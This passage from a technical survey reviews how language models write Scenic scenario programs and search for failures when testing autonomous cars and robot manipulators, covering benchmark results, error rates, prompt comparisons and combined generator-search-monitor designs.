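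Programs with correct syntax can also frequently fail to produce a simulation. Bauerfeind and colleagues describe a study by Xu that recreated 100 real crashes. Only 9% of programs compiled when the prompt contained no examples, compared with 90% when it contained both examples and step-by-step reasoning. Xu also trained a small model for this task, and 99.9% of its programs compiled, but only 58.7% produced a valid simulation. Repairing programs using error messages and swapping in a different road map together raised the share of working simulations by only about two percentage points. Automatic repair therefore seems much better at fixing syntax than at finding a workable scene.

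### Comparing prompts and models

Bauerfeind and colleagues built a collection of 146 Scenic programs with descriptions and set aside 30 for testing, ten at each of three levels of difficulty. They compared 13 language models and 14 ways of prompting them, without a repair step. The table shows GPT-4o's results with some of the prompts.

| Added to the description | Compiled | Produced a scene |
|---|---|---|
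| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Three examples | 37% | 20% |
| Three similar examples | 67% | 60% |
| Reasoning steps and documentation | 23% | 10% |
| Reasoning steps, documentation and three similar examples | 87% | 70% |
| A plan and documentation | 7% | 0% |
| A plan, documentation and three similar examples | 70% | 53% |

Including similar examples in the prompt made by far the largest difference. Documentation helped little without them, and adding a plan to the examples hardly improved the results. The best prompt cost about two cents per program.

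The test may overstate how well retrieval would work in a new setting. The researchers generated 29 of the 146 programs from a single template and adapted many others from the same few sources, so the closest example may sometimes have needed only small changes. Someone testing a robot in a kitchen has no such collection. The Scenic 3 programs that LIBERO-Infinity derives from existing robot tasks could serve as the first examples, although they don't include people.

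With the best prompt for each model, the shares that compiled and produced a scene didn't rise steadily with size.

| Model | Compiled | Produced a scene |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 73% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% |

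With 30 tests, one program changes a score by more than three points, so the smaller differences mean little. The smallest model in the table has the highest scores in both columns, but its programs were often wrong. They left out important objects or added extra ones, and some simulations didn't resemble the description at all.

To measure this, 11 researchers with experience in the automotive field rated the simulations from five of the models. GPT-4o scored highest of the five, with 52.8 points out of 100, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which can run on a tester's own computer, scored about 88% as much. The hand-checked reference programs scored 93.8. GPT-4o produced 20 simulations for the 30 descriptions. If the 10 missing ones counted as zero, the 20 that ran averaged about 79 points, and most of GPT-4o's lost points came from programs that didn't run.

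The five models together earned 67% of the possible points on easy scenarios, 47% on medium ones and 24% on hard ones. The hard scenarios tended to have longer programs, more moving agents and custom behaviours. The knife test is short, but it may be harder than other short programs because it has a custom behaviour and depends on precise timing.

The share of programs that produced a scene correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.3, compared with 0.8 for a measure of how closely the code matched the reference program. Both figures are based on only five models. For individual programs, even the text comparisons correlated weakly with the ratings, at about 0.15 to 0.35. This makes sense, since changing `-0.7` to `0.7` barely alters the text but can reverse the test.

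These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and language models have since become much better at programming, so current models probably have lower error rates. Better coding ability should reduce syntax errors most, but it won't resolve whether "left" in a tester's description means the robot's left or the tester's.

The more recent *ScenicRules*, published in February 2026, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn accident reports into programs, after condensing each report to one paragraph. Each program took about 30 seconds to generate and usually needed only minor corrections by hand. Errors persisted mainly in complicated spatial relations and behaviours, which are the parts that matter most in the knife test. The study doesn't report how often these errors occurred.

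The same team avoided language models for ordinary traffic. The user fills in a form that lists each agent's type, manoeuvre and position relative to the car under test, and a conventional program turns the form into Scenic code. This limits users to the options on the form, but it could make the task easier for a language model, which would only have to fill in the form. A form for kitchen tests could have separate fields for the side of the counter and the point of view, which would expose the left-right confusion before any simulation ran.

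### Leaving the arithmetic to a solver

Some scenario descriptions require precise timing, which language models often get wrong. In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a separate solver to work out the timing. GPT-5 writes the scenario's conditions as constraints in pseudocode, then translates them into Python for Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. A constraint might require another car to start braking when it is 20 m from the point where its path crosses that of the car under test.

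The method divides each car's journey along its lane into phases. Within a phase, the distance travelled after t seconds is

vt + ½at²,

where v is the speed at the start of the phase and a is the acceleration. The solver chooses the starting position and the speed, acceleration and duration of each phase so that all the constraints hold.

In the knife task, the tester might want the hand to reach the cup just as the robot carries the knife past it. If the hand needs about 1.1 seconds to get there and the robot is due to pass after 8 seconds, the hand must start at 8 − 1.1 = 6.9 seconds. If the robot slows down and will pass a second later, the start time changes to 7.9 seconds. Rong and colleagues handle such changes by rerunning the solver during the simulation, with the latest positions as new constraints.

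They wrote 80 descriptions of two cars meeting at an intersection, used 20 to develop the method and tested it on the other 60. The method succeeded more often than ProSim, a neural network that simulates traffic, even though they gave ProSim waypoints from the solver's own plans. ProSim most often failed on timing, for example by not accelerating enough to reach the crossing point at the same time as the car under test. In a separate test on four scenarios with hand-written constraints, replanning during the run gave a 23% higher success rate than planning once at the start, but it made a large difference in only two scenarios.

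A solver handles tight constraints well because it can find exact values that random draws would miss. It can also often prove that no solution exists, where Scenic would run out of attempts. On its own, a solver returns one solution rather than a distribution over scenes, so Rong and colleagues get variation by leaving named distances in the description and filling in different values. The solver also can't detect constraints that are based on a misunderstanding, because it solves whatever constraints it is given.

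The evidence comes from one map, with one other car at a time. GPT-5 takes several minutes to write the constraints for each scenario, but the solver usually finishes in a fraction of a second, so a tester can reuse the same constraints for many runs.

### Learning how rooms are arranged

To generate an indoor scene, a language model has to place many objects that belong together, such as chairs around a table. *From Programs to Poses* (Hsu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents FactoredScenes, which first learns a library of functions for such patterns. Its programs are in Python, not Scenic.

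The learning alternates between two steps. In the first, a language model rewrites professionally designed room layouts as programs, and the system runs each program and keeps those that reproduce the original layout. In the second, the language model looks for patterns in the successful programs and proposes new functions based on them. The library began with two functions and gained others that line objects up, arrange them in a grid, place them symmetrically, or cluster them around another object, so one line can put four chairs around a table.

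To test the library, Hsu and colleagues asked a language model to invent the same number of functions without seeing any rooms. When they rewrote scans of real rooms as programs, the learned functions appeared 2.53 times per program on average, compared with 0.34 for the invented ones. Programs written with either set reproduced the rooms accurately, because a program can always list every object separately. The learned library makes programs shorter and easier to read, but these figures don't show that it prevents mistakes.

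Real furniture is rarely perfectly straight, so a separate neural network predicts each object's angle. It starts with main objects such as tables, then turns the chairs to suit them. For bedrooms, this brought the layouts much closer to real ones on a standard measure of similarity, while turning each object at random made them slightly worse than leaving everything straight. A Scenic program that adds independent noise to every chair's angle has the same weakness as random turning, but the tester can avoid it by defining the chairs' angles relative to the table.

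Hsu and colleagues also showed people pairs of rooms, one real and one generated, and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the real room 67% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. Some generated rooms contained errors that no compiler would catch, such as nightstands beside the middle of the bed instead of its head. The study didn't put a robot in the rooms, so it doesn't show whether a robot could work in them.

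### Programs from demonstrations

Some behaviours are easier to show than to describe. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), Kim, He and colleagues used a mixed-reality headset that adds virtual players to the user's surroundings. The user acts out what a person should do and explains it aloud. A vision-language model then writes a Scenic program from the images, the transcript and a list of available actions and conditions.

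Twenty experienced football players without programming experience taught the system tactics such as luring a defender away from a teammate. They judged the system's first programs to be 70% correct on average when run. The programs also contained 77% of the steps and transitions in the diagrams that participants drew of their own tactics. One round of feedback raised this share by about 17 points among participants whose programs had room to improve, and most participants gave only one round. Correctness rose by about 7 points, which was not statistically significant.

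The mistakes often produced no error message. In one demonstration, a player moved to the side of the field and stayed close to a teammate but mentioned only moving to the side, so the program allowed positions far from the teammate. In another case, a participant ended some feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model took this as an instruction and cut the program short.

Some programs also got stuck waiting for a condition that never became true. This was the problem for four of the seven participants whose programs didn't improve. In the knife test, such an error could make a robot look safe. If the hand waits until the knife is 1.95 m above the floor instead of 0.95 m, it will never move, and the robot will satisfy the safety rule in every run.

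Kim and colleagues also tried a factory scene in which a mobile robot fetches a box for a worker to pack. All three participants created the interaction they wanted. Three people are too few to estimate an error rate, but the example shows that the method can describe people working with robots. But the method depends on a ready-made set of actions and can't work out how fingers should grip an object.

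### Systems for robot manipulation

No published system seems to use a language model to write Scenic programs specifically for testing robot arms. Several recent systems generate manipulation scenes in other formats from language.

*LADEV* (2024) was an early platform for testing vision-language-action models this way. It builds a simulated environment from a simple description, and its batch mode creates many test scenes from one command, so the tester doesn't have to set up each scene by hand.

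The closest counterpart to writing Scenic programs is *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), a simulation platform for humanoid robots. A language model breaks a request down into objects, their properties and what the robot should do with them. The system then searches a library for matching object models, using phrases such as "yellow cube", and the language model writes code in a specialised scene language. The system converts the result to files for Isaac Sim. It can produce thousands of scenes within minutes, along with a graph of the objects and their relations for evaluating the task later.

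*SR-Platform* (2026) turns a free-form description of a workspace into a scene for the MuJoCo simulator, with a robot and a position for each object. This is a concrete scenario in Zhao and colleagues' terms. To search for failures, a tester would still have to decide which positions may vary and by how much, choices that would be explicit in a Scenic program.

The error rates for driving don't apply directly to such systems. A road map already contains lanes and directions, which constrain where a car can go, while a kitchen program has to specify heights, contacts and which objects fit inside which. Language models may therefore write more programs with no valid scene for robots than for driving, even if newer models make fewer syntax errors.

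### Checking that the program depicts the request

A compiler can't detect that a scenario program puts a knife on the wrong side of the counter, and there is no agreed measure that can. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that all the earlier reviews they examined listed the lack of standard measures of scenario quality as a problem.

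One option is to turn the description into a second program that checks the first. *ReGen* (2025) does something similar for driving and manipulation. It starts from a behaviour, such as a car changing lanes, and has a language model propose situations that could explain it, such as an approaching ambulance. The model then writes symbolic constraints, which the system uses to check the scenario as it builds the simulation.

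For the knife test, a useful check would be whether the knife crosses the centre line of the counter in successful runs. If the knife started on the wrong side, it would cross in almost none of them. A second check could confirm that the hand moves while the knife is in the gripper, which would catch a hand that moves too early or not at all.

Such checks work only if they don't repeat the original misunderstanding. If the same language model writes the program and the check in one conversation, it may take the robot's point of view both times, and the check will pass despite the error. *EmbodiedStudio* (2026), which creates scenes and task requirements together, adds an independent review to the feedback from the simulator. A tester can also write the one or two most important checks by hand and watch a few runs, which takes minutes and doesn't require knowing Scenic.

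## Using a language model as the search method

Bayesian optimisation uses only the knife program's four numbers and a score, so it would search the same way whether the fourth number set when a hand starts to move or how bright a lamp is. A language model can also use what the numbers mean. If the prompt explains that the drawer is on the right and that a person will reach for the cup, the model can propose a knife on the left before anyone runs a simulation.

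In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) tested a language model as the search method on 21 standard falsification problems. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, often needed far fewer simulations than the other tools, but it failed on some systems that other tools falsified easily.

### Optimisation by prompting

LLM-Falsifier builds on optimisation by prompting (OPRO), introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). OPRO's prompt describes a problem in ordinary language and lists earlier solutions with their scores. The language model proposes several new solutions, a separate program scores them, and the best ones go into the next prompt.

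*In-Context Symbolic Regression* (2024) uses a language model to fit a function to a set of points. The prompt lists the functions tried so far and the error of each, and the method relies on the model to extend the pattern towards a smaller error. On small problems, OPRO sometimes matched or beat hand-designed algorithms. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) examined the limits of smaller models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, as optimisers.

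In falsification, every proposal requires a simulation, so LLM-Falsifier changes the procedure. It starts without any results, asks the model for one test at a time, and keeps the ten most recent tests in the prompt, whatever their scores.

### What the prompt contains

One of the test systems is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The requirement G[0,20](speed ≤ 120) means that the car must not go faster than 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each test consists of ten numbers. Seven set the throttle at evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds, three set the brake, and the simulator fills in the values between them.

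| Part of the prompt | In the car example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | G[0,20](speed ≤ 120) |
| Named inputs | "Throttle level at t=0.0s", from 0 to 100, and so on |
| Past tests | The ten numbers and the robustness of each test |
| Output values | The speed at the moments that the inputs refer to |
| Critical time | 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6 |

The values in the last row come from a near miss. The throttle was fully open at the first three points (0, 8.3 and 16.7 seconds) and closed at the other four, and the brake was off. The car reached 119.6 at 20 seconds, so the robustness was +0.42. It exceeded 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applied. With the throttle open at all seven points, the car reached 120.2 within the 20 seconds, which violated the requirement and gave a robustness of −0.21.

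### Critical time

The critical time is the moment in a run that determines the robustness. For an "always" requirement, this is when the margin is smallest, and for an "eventually" requirement, it is when the margin is largest. If "and" joins two requirements, the critical time comes from the one with the lower robustness. If several moments tie, LLM-Falsifier uses the earliest.

In the near miss, only the critical time shows that the speed came closest to the limit at 20 seconds, because the prompt lists the speed at 16.7 and 25 seconds. The throttle was already closing by 20 seconds. Opening it fully at the fourth point, 25 seconds, would keep it open throughout the first 20 seconds and produce the violation.

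When one time operator contains another, the critical time comes from the inner one. For example, G[0,10] F[1,3](x ≥ 0) requires that, for every moment in the first ten seconds, x is at least zero at some point between one and three seconds later. In an example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the outer operator has its lowest score at 2 seconds. The inner operator then covers the window from 3 to 5 seconds, where x peaks at 0.6 at 3 seconds. The critical time is therefore 3 seconds, and lowering x slightly at that moment reduced the robustness to 0.54.

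In the knife run scored earlier, the critical time for the safety rule is 10 seconds, when the blade was 0.19 m from the hand. If the tester combines the safety rule with the drawer requirement, the drawer requirement has the lower margin, so the critical time becomes the moment when the knife was furthest inside the drawer. That would steer the language model away from the near miss with the hand, which is another reason to score the two requirements separately.

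### Results on the competition benchmarks

The 21 specifications come from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for falsification tools. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran LLM-Falsifier ten times on each, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. They stopped each run after 100 simulations to save money, while the competition allowed the other tools 1,500. They ranked the tools by how many of the ten runs found a counterexample, then by the average number of simulations in the successful runs.

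LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 specifications, including two ties. On six, it found a counterexample in the first simulation of every run. Its main rival was FReaK, which Bak also helped to develop. FReaK fits a simple model to past simulations and computes the input with the lowest predicted robustness. For seven of the specifications, the table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations.

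| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays at or below 120 for 20 s | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| Car stays below 35 for 4 s if the engine speed stays low | 10 (3.3) | 10 (7.4) | 10 (74.4) |
| Five cars in a line all keep their distance | 10 (9.0) | 10 (110.5) | 7 (338.1) |
| The last two of the five cars repeatedly stay well apart for 5 s | 5 (58.6) | 10 (176.7) | 0 |
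| Magnet settles after its target position changes | 1 (97.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 0 | 10 (8.7) | 1 (923.0) |
| Steam pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | 0 | 10 (45.1) | Not tested |

The study's table lists random sampling as failing on four specifications, including the steam condenser. However, the *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the rivals' scores, states that the competition didn't assess random sampling on those four.

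Their report also makes the six first-try successes look less remarkable. It describes the hints that engineers wrote for another tool, ATheNA, after studying how each system works. For all six specifications, the hint is to push the inputs towards an extreme, such as full throttle with no brake. A conventional search could start at these extremes too. Holding each pedal at one end of its range gives only four combinations, and one of them breaks the speed limit. FReaK also falsified one of the six specifications, that an aircraft must not hit the ground, in the first simulation of every run.

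The result for the five cars is more impressive. The first car has to change speed in a way that makes another pair of cars come too close to each other, and LLM-Falsifier found such a manoeuvre with about a twelfth as many simulations as FReaK. With the smaller gpt-5-nano, it succeeded in only one run out of ten, and with the open model gpt-oss-20b in none. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better on problems that require this kind of planning.

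### What each kind of information contributed

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tested simpler prompts, this time with gpt-5-nano. The simplest contained only numbered inputs, their ranges and past scores. Each column below adds to the prompt in the column before it.

| Requirement | Scores only | Requirement and names | Output values | Critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays at or below 120 for 20 s | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
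| Car stays below 50 for 8 s if the engine speed stays low | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| A nested rule about the gaps between five cars | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |

On the first requirement, telling the model the requirement and the names of the inputs and output cut the average number of simulations from 25.2 to 1.4. Because these were all added in the same step, the whole reduction can't be attributed to the input names. Names would still help, since a model that reads "throttle", "brake" and "speed" can infer how to make a car go fast, while one that reads "dimension 1" has to find out by trial and error.

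To violate the second requirement, the car must exceed a speed of 50 in the first eight seconds while the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, so full throttle doesn't work. Names raised the number of successful runs, but adding output values, which show when a test used too much throttle, reduced the number of simulations most.

On the third requirement, the added information made the search worse. The language model may have stuck to a plausible but wrong plan. With its full prompt, gpt-5-mini succeeded in every run, taking 17.1 simulations on average, so a stronger model seems less prone to this problem.

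GLLMPro, a similar tool in the 2026 competition, also had trouble with the nested rule. It uses GPT-5 to propose up to eight tests at a time and discards invalid or repeated ones before simulating them (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). On the nested rule, it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, averaging 250.9 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in all 10, averaging 37.4. These tests used a different input format from LLM-Falsifier's, so the two tools' figures aren't directly comparable.

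### Where the method failed

LLM-Falsifier found no counterexample for four specifications: two about gears, one about the magnet and one about the steam condenser. For a second magnet specification, it found a counterexample in one of ten runs.

The gear specifications give flat scores: because a gear is a whole number, many different tests receive the same robustness, such as 0.5. LLM-Falsifier can still succeed with flat scores. It found a violation in every run on the matching rules for second and third gear, where violations are common enough for random sampling to find one in about 4 and 19 simulations, respectively. It failed on the rules for first and fourth gear, where random sampling usually found no violation in 1,500 simulations.

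The input names gave too little help on the magnet system, where a neural network holds a magnet at a target position and the test varies that target. Calling the input a "reference" position doesn't show which changes the network handles badly. Random sampling falsified this system in all ten runs, using an average of 38.6 simulations. The lower limit of 100 simulations doesn't explain the difference, because at that average random sampling would succeed within 100 about 93% of the time.

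A larger simulation budget can help a language model find failures. With up to 1,500 simulations, GLLMPro falsified both magnet specifications in every run, needing 158 and 170 simulations on average. Random sampling needed 277 on the first specification and succeeded in only four runs on the second. GLLMPro also succeeded every time on the first-gear and fourth-gear rules, which are easier in its input format, but it needed more simulations than random sampling (36 against 21, and 161 against 48).

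### The cost of each proposal

A search that uses fewer simulations isn't necessarily faster. On the car problems, each step took an average of 4.4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b, 10.9 with gpt-5-nano and 81.8 with gpt-5-mini, which produced long reasoning before answering. The whole evaluation cost around $100.

If one run of the knife task takes 20 seconds to simulate, a search with gpt-5-mini would need about 100 seconds per test, enough time for random sampling to run five tests. If one scene in 100 leads to a failure, random sampling would need about 33 minutes on average to find one, so the language model would have to find one within about 20 tests to save time. Random sampling can also run its tests in parallel, while LLM-Falsifier waits for each result before proposing the next test. The method makes most sense when a single simulation takes several minutes, or when random sampling almost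 never finds a failure.

### Could the language model have known the answers?

The benchmarks are public, and some are old. In the *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report*, Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues (2023) already listed nearly all of the same requirements and called the car model a standard benchmark. A language model's training data may include descriptions of these systems, and perhaps of inputs that make them fail. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

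The comparison of prompts can't show whether the model relies on reasoning about throttles and brakes or on recognising the benchmark. Removing the names prevents that reasoning but also removes the clues that would let the model recognise the benchmark, so either explanation could account for the rise from 1.4 to 25.2 simulations.

There is little need to assume that the model relied on memory for the car's speed limit. The researchers could read the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, which was simply that exceeding 120 would take a high throttle and a low brake. LLM-Falsifier's failure to ever break the first-gear rule is also some evidence against memorised answers, because the hints in the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues include throttle values for breaking it. However, the report may have appeared too late to be in the models' training data.

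On a third magnet specification, gpt-5-nano found a counterexample in the first simulation of every run, even when the prompt contained no names and no requirement. The model then had nothing to reason from and almost nothing to recognise, so this first-try success must have another cause. Language models tend to try simple values first, such as the middle or end of each range, and these probably happened to violate the requirement.

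A better test would use a newly built system that has informative names but that no public document describes. A company's own robot scenes could work.

### What might carry over to robot arms

The benchmarks are cars, an aircraft, a levitating magnet and a steam condenser, and none is a robot arm. Four of the 21 specifications involve a neural-network controller, and LLM-Falsifier reliably falsified only the one that needed no names. This is a poor sign for testing vision-language-action models, which are much larger networks, although the uninformative inputs may explain this result instead.

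In the knife task, a language model can reason about the hand's timing and the side of the counter because both inputs have a clear meaning. Suppose the hand starts after 2 seconds and rests beside the cup from about 3 seconds. If the output values show that the robot carries the knife past the cup at 8 seconds, the model could propose a delay of about 7 seconds, so that the hand is still moving when the blade arrives. The tester would have to include the positions of the knife and the hand in the prompt.

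A language model may have its greatest advantage over a numerical search in choosing object types, because its training text includes a lot about which objects are slippery, transparent or easy to confuse. For example, it might place two similar cans side by side. VLATest found that a robot picked up the wrong can in a scene like this. No one seems to have tested whether a language model's guesses find failures faster than FATE-VLA's random forest.

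A few millimetres can decide whether a grasp succeeds, but nothing in the description indicates which positions will cause a failure, so a language model has little to guide its choice of small offsets. The closest comparison among the benchmarks is the steam condenser, whose input varies only between 3.99 and 4.01. LLM-Falsifier never falsified it, while FReaK did so in every run.

Pass-or-fail checkers, which most robot benchmarks use, would cause the same trouble as the gears. They also make the critical time useless. If the requirement is that the gripper eventually lets go of the knife, and it never does, every moment of the run has the same score. LLM-Falsifier would then report the earliest moment, which is the start of the run, before anything has happened. A graded score would help, as it does with other search methods.

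Failures may be hardest to find in a well-trained policy. Its developers have probably already tested the situations that look dangerous to a person, and a language model is likely to propose those first. The remaining failures may depend on exact positions or on quirks of the network, which can't be seen in a description of the scene. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest letting a language model explore broadly and a numerical optimiser make the fine adjustments, but they haven't tested that combination.

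## Combining a language-model proposer, a scenario program and a search

A language model can suggest putting a toaster between the robot's camera and a person's hand, which a search over the knife program's four numbers could never do. But a numerical search is better suited to finding exactly where the toaster should stand. It therefore makes sense to combine the two, using a scenario program to connect the model's suggestions to the search and a fixed monitor to check the results. No published system seems to combine all these parts for a robot arm, so the evidence comes from systems that combine some of them.

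### Which part decides what

In the combined design, the language model suggests objects, relations, events and possibly extra requirements, but no numbers. For the knife task, it might propose that a toaster stands between the camera and the cup, and that the person reaches for the cup while the robot is holding the knife. The scenario program gives each unspecified quantity a range and excludes invalid scenes. The search then picks values within those ranges, and the monitor checks whether the robot failed.

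*Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Mughees, Sudheerbabu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way to test a simulated oil-cooling system for a ship's engine. The prompt forbids numbers in the test goals. A goal might be that the engine load suddenly rises and the oil temperature settles back to its set point. A later step adds the numbers, and code decides the result using six kinds of check, such as whether a value stays within bounds. An expert can therefore judge first whether a situation is worth testing, and later whether the values are realistic.

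Speed is another reason not to have the language model choose the numerical values. LLM-Falsifier took about 82 seconds per test with gpt-5-mini. At that rate, 220 tests would take five hours, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model, while ten proposals would take about 14 minutes.

The monitor has to be separate because a model that judges its own tests can repeat its own mistakes, which is also why a generated program needs an independent check. For scenario writing, *AutonomyLens* (2026) similarly treats whatever the language model writes as a proposal that still needs validation and review.

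### The loop and its checks

Each step needs its own check, because an error that gets through costs more simulation time later.

| Step | Check | What goes back if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The language model writes a proposal | The library contains every object, behaviour and signal, and the proposal is new | The unknown name, or the earlier proposal it repeats |
| Code turns the proposal into a Scenic program | The program compiles, and at least one draw in 50 is valid | The error message, or the condition that rejects most draws |
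| The simulator loads a few scenes | Objects stay still for a second, and a scripted controller can do the task | The object that moved, or the step that failed |
| The search sets the numbers and the simulator runs the policy | The intended event took place | The time at which the event should have started |
| The monitor scores the run | The requirement is the approved version | Nothing; the test stops until a person has looked at it |

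The search receives a score after every run, while the language model receives a summary after each batch. For each proposal, the summary could give the smallest margin and when it occurred, the number of runs in which the robot finished the task, and the reason for any rejection.

The fast part of the loop already exists for driving. ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems* describes a pipeline whose example settings stop a simulation after 40 seconds and end the whole session after five retries. If a language model supplies the scenarios, dropping the faulty proposal and continuing with the others would be better.

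Testers can easily forget to check that the event took place. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into simulated manipulation tasks, such as swapping two objects in the instruction or delaying the commands to one arm, and checked that each fault had taken effect before judging safety. They tested all 74 suitable combinations of task, policy and fault but obtained valid evidence for only 63. Likewise, if the hand in the knife task moves after the knife is already in the drawer, the run should count as invalid, not as a pass.

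### Helping the search start in the right place

Placing a hazard far from the robot's path wastes test runs. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by first running the policy without the hazard, recording where the gripper travels, grasps or shakes, and then putting a risky object in one of those places. If the robot doesn't hit the object, the search moves the object towards the point where the gripper came closest, halving the step whenever the new position would be physically impossible. With up to ten moves, the method produced the intended unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of runs with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5.

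A tester could use the same idea to set the ranges in a scenario program. Suppose the robot, working alone, carries the knife past the cup between 6 and 9 seconds into the run. The hand needs about 1.1 seconds to arrive, so a delay of 4 to 9 seconds would cover the dangerous moments with a margin. However, ranges fitted to one policy would make a comparison with another unfair, because the second policy may pass the cup at a different time.

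The search can also produce invalid scenes. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, which repairs such scenes instead of discarding them. It varies 25 numbers, including object positions, camera pose and colours. If the instruction mentions the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved the two apart, a solver moves them back together with the smallest possible change. Larger changes lower the scene's score more, which steers the search away from invalid scenes.

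Repairing invalid draws instead of rejecting them saves draws but distorts the distribution. In the knife program, repair would move every knife from the excluded middle of the counter to exactly 0.35 m left or right of the centre line. Half of all uniform draws would end up at those two positions, so a failure rate computed from the repaired draws would be a poor estimate of the rate under the intended distribution.

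### Whole programs, templates or rankings

The language model can have more or less freedom. If it writes whole Scenic programs, it can describe any event the library supports, but it can also make all the programming errors described earlier.

Templates prevent most of these errors. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a request for a traffic scenario into a form with fields for location, road types, traffic density, vehicle mix and duration. Map data and a traffic simulator supply the geometry and the motion. Of 200 requests, 193 led to a scenario that ran, compared with 144 for an earlier tool, Scenario Factory 2.0. To change an existing scenario, the model edits properties such as a vehicle's route or driving style, and the simulator computes the movement. At least 94% of these edits were physically valid, compared with 31% for an earlier language-model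 system.

The language model can't propose anything that the template has no field for, such as a person taking the knife from the gripper. One remedy is an extra field for ideas that don't fit. A person reads these ideas from time to time and decides which new fields to add to the template.

The most restricted option is to let the scenario program draw several hundred valid scenes and have the language model rank them by how likely the robot is to fail. This prevents the model from producing an invalid scene, but also from adding objects that the program doesn't include. PlannerForge offers some indirect evidence for this approach. When it used a language model to find the scenario that matched a description, the right one came first in 92.0% of cases, compared with 67.5% for a keyword search. However, matching a description is much easier than predicting where a robot will fail.

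In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) tested ways to divide the choice of tests between a language model and a surrogate model. Their main example was a vision system that detects other aircraft. The language model chose one keyword from each of five lists, such as time of day and cloud cover, which allowed 1,440 combinations. In one version, the language model could consult the surrogate at any step. In another, the surrogate overrode the language model's choice on a fraction of the steps. Overriding worked significantly better, partly because the language model sometimes repeated inputs even when it could consult the surrogate.

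In a simpler test with coloured digits, the language model did much better when the classifier's training data lacked one digit or one colour entirely than when it lacked ten random digit-colour pairs. This suggests that a language model helps most when failures follow a pattern that words can describe. None of these tests involved manipulation.

For a kitchen robot, a template with a few overrides from the surrogate is probably the best place to start. Whole programs are worth the extra checking when the tester needs a kind of event that the template lacks.

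### RVSG: people around a mobile robot

RVSG comes closest to applying a language-model proposer with feedback to a commercial robot. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed it with the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics and describe it in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*. They tested the company's TIAGo OMNI Base, a wheeled robot, in a simulated warehouse containing two people.

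The system gives GPT-4.1 a labelled map, the robot's route and a requirement to violate. The model describes a situation, assigns each person a task and turns the tasks into paths between grid points. It then checks and revises its output. A separate program moves the simulated people, who can react to the robot and to each other.

After each simulation in RVSG, the language model receives the score and everyone's positions over time. It revises the people's paths four times, then writes a new situation from a prompt that includes the earlier situations and their scores. Ten situations with five versions each make 50 simulations for each route and requirement. RVSG has no scenario program or numerical search, so the language model also chooses the exact grid points.

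The main baseline was the same system without feedback or memory. Wu and colleagues left random search out of the main experiment because RVSG had significantly outperformed it in a pilot study. The table gives the lowest and highest results over five routes.

| Goal of the test | Without feedback | RVSG | Routes where RVSG did better | Routes where its runs were more varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
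| Bring the robot close to objects (average distance, m) | 1.95–3.72 | 0.39–1.50 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Make it move jerkily (higher is worse for the robot) | 0.61–1.64 | 1.22–2.70 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Delay it (seconds to reach the goal) | 20.4–31.2 | 21.0–33.2 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

RVSG was much better at bringing the robot close to objects. Collisions with people rose from 0.7 to 8.0 on one route, but only from 1.2 to 1.3 on another. The delays were small, between 2% and 7%.

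Part of the improvement may come from selection. RVSG keeps the best of five versions of each situation, which would improve the scores even if the feedback were useless. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the baseline had the same number of simulations to choose from.

The distance score is also a poor measure of danger because it averages over the whole run. If a person walks 1 m from the robot for 20 seconds, the average is 1 m. If a person stays 3 m away for 19 seconds and then steps to within 0.1 m for one second, the average is 2.86 m. The search would therefore rank the harmless run as more dangerous. An "always" requirement would rank the two runs correctly.

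### VLAMotor: a language model that repairs failures

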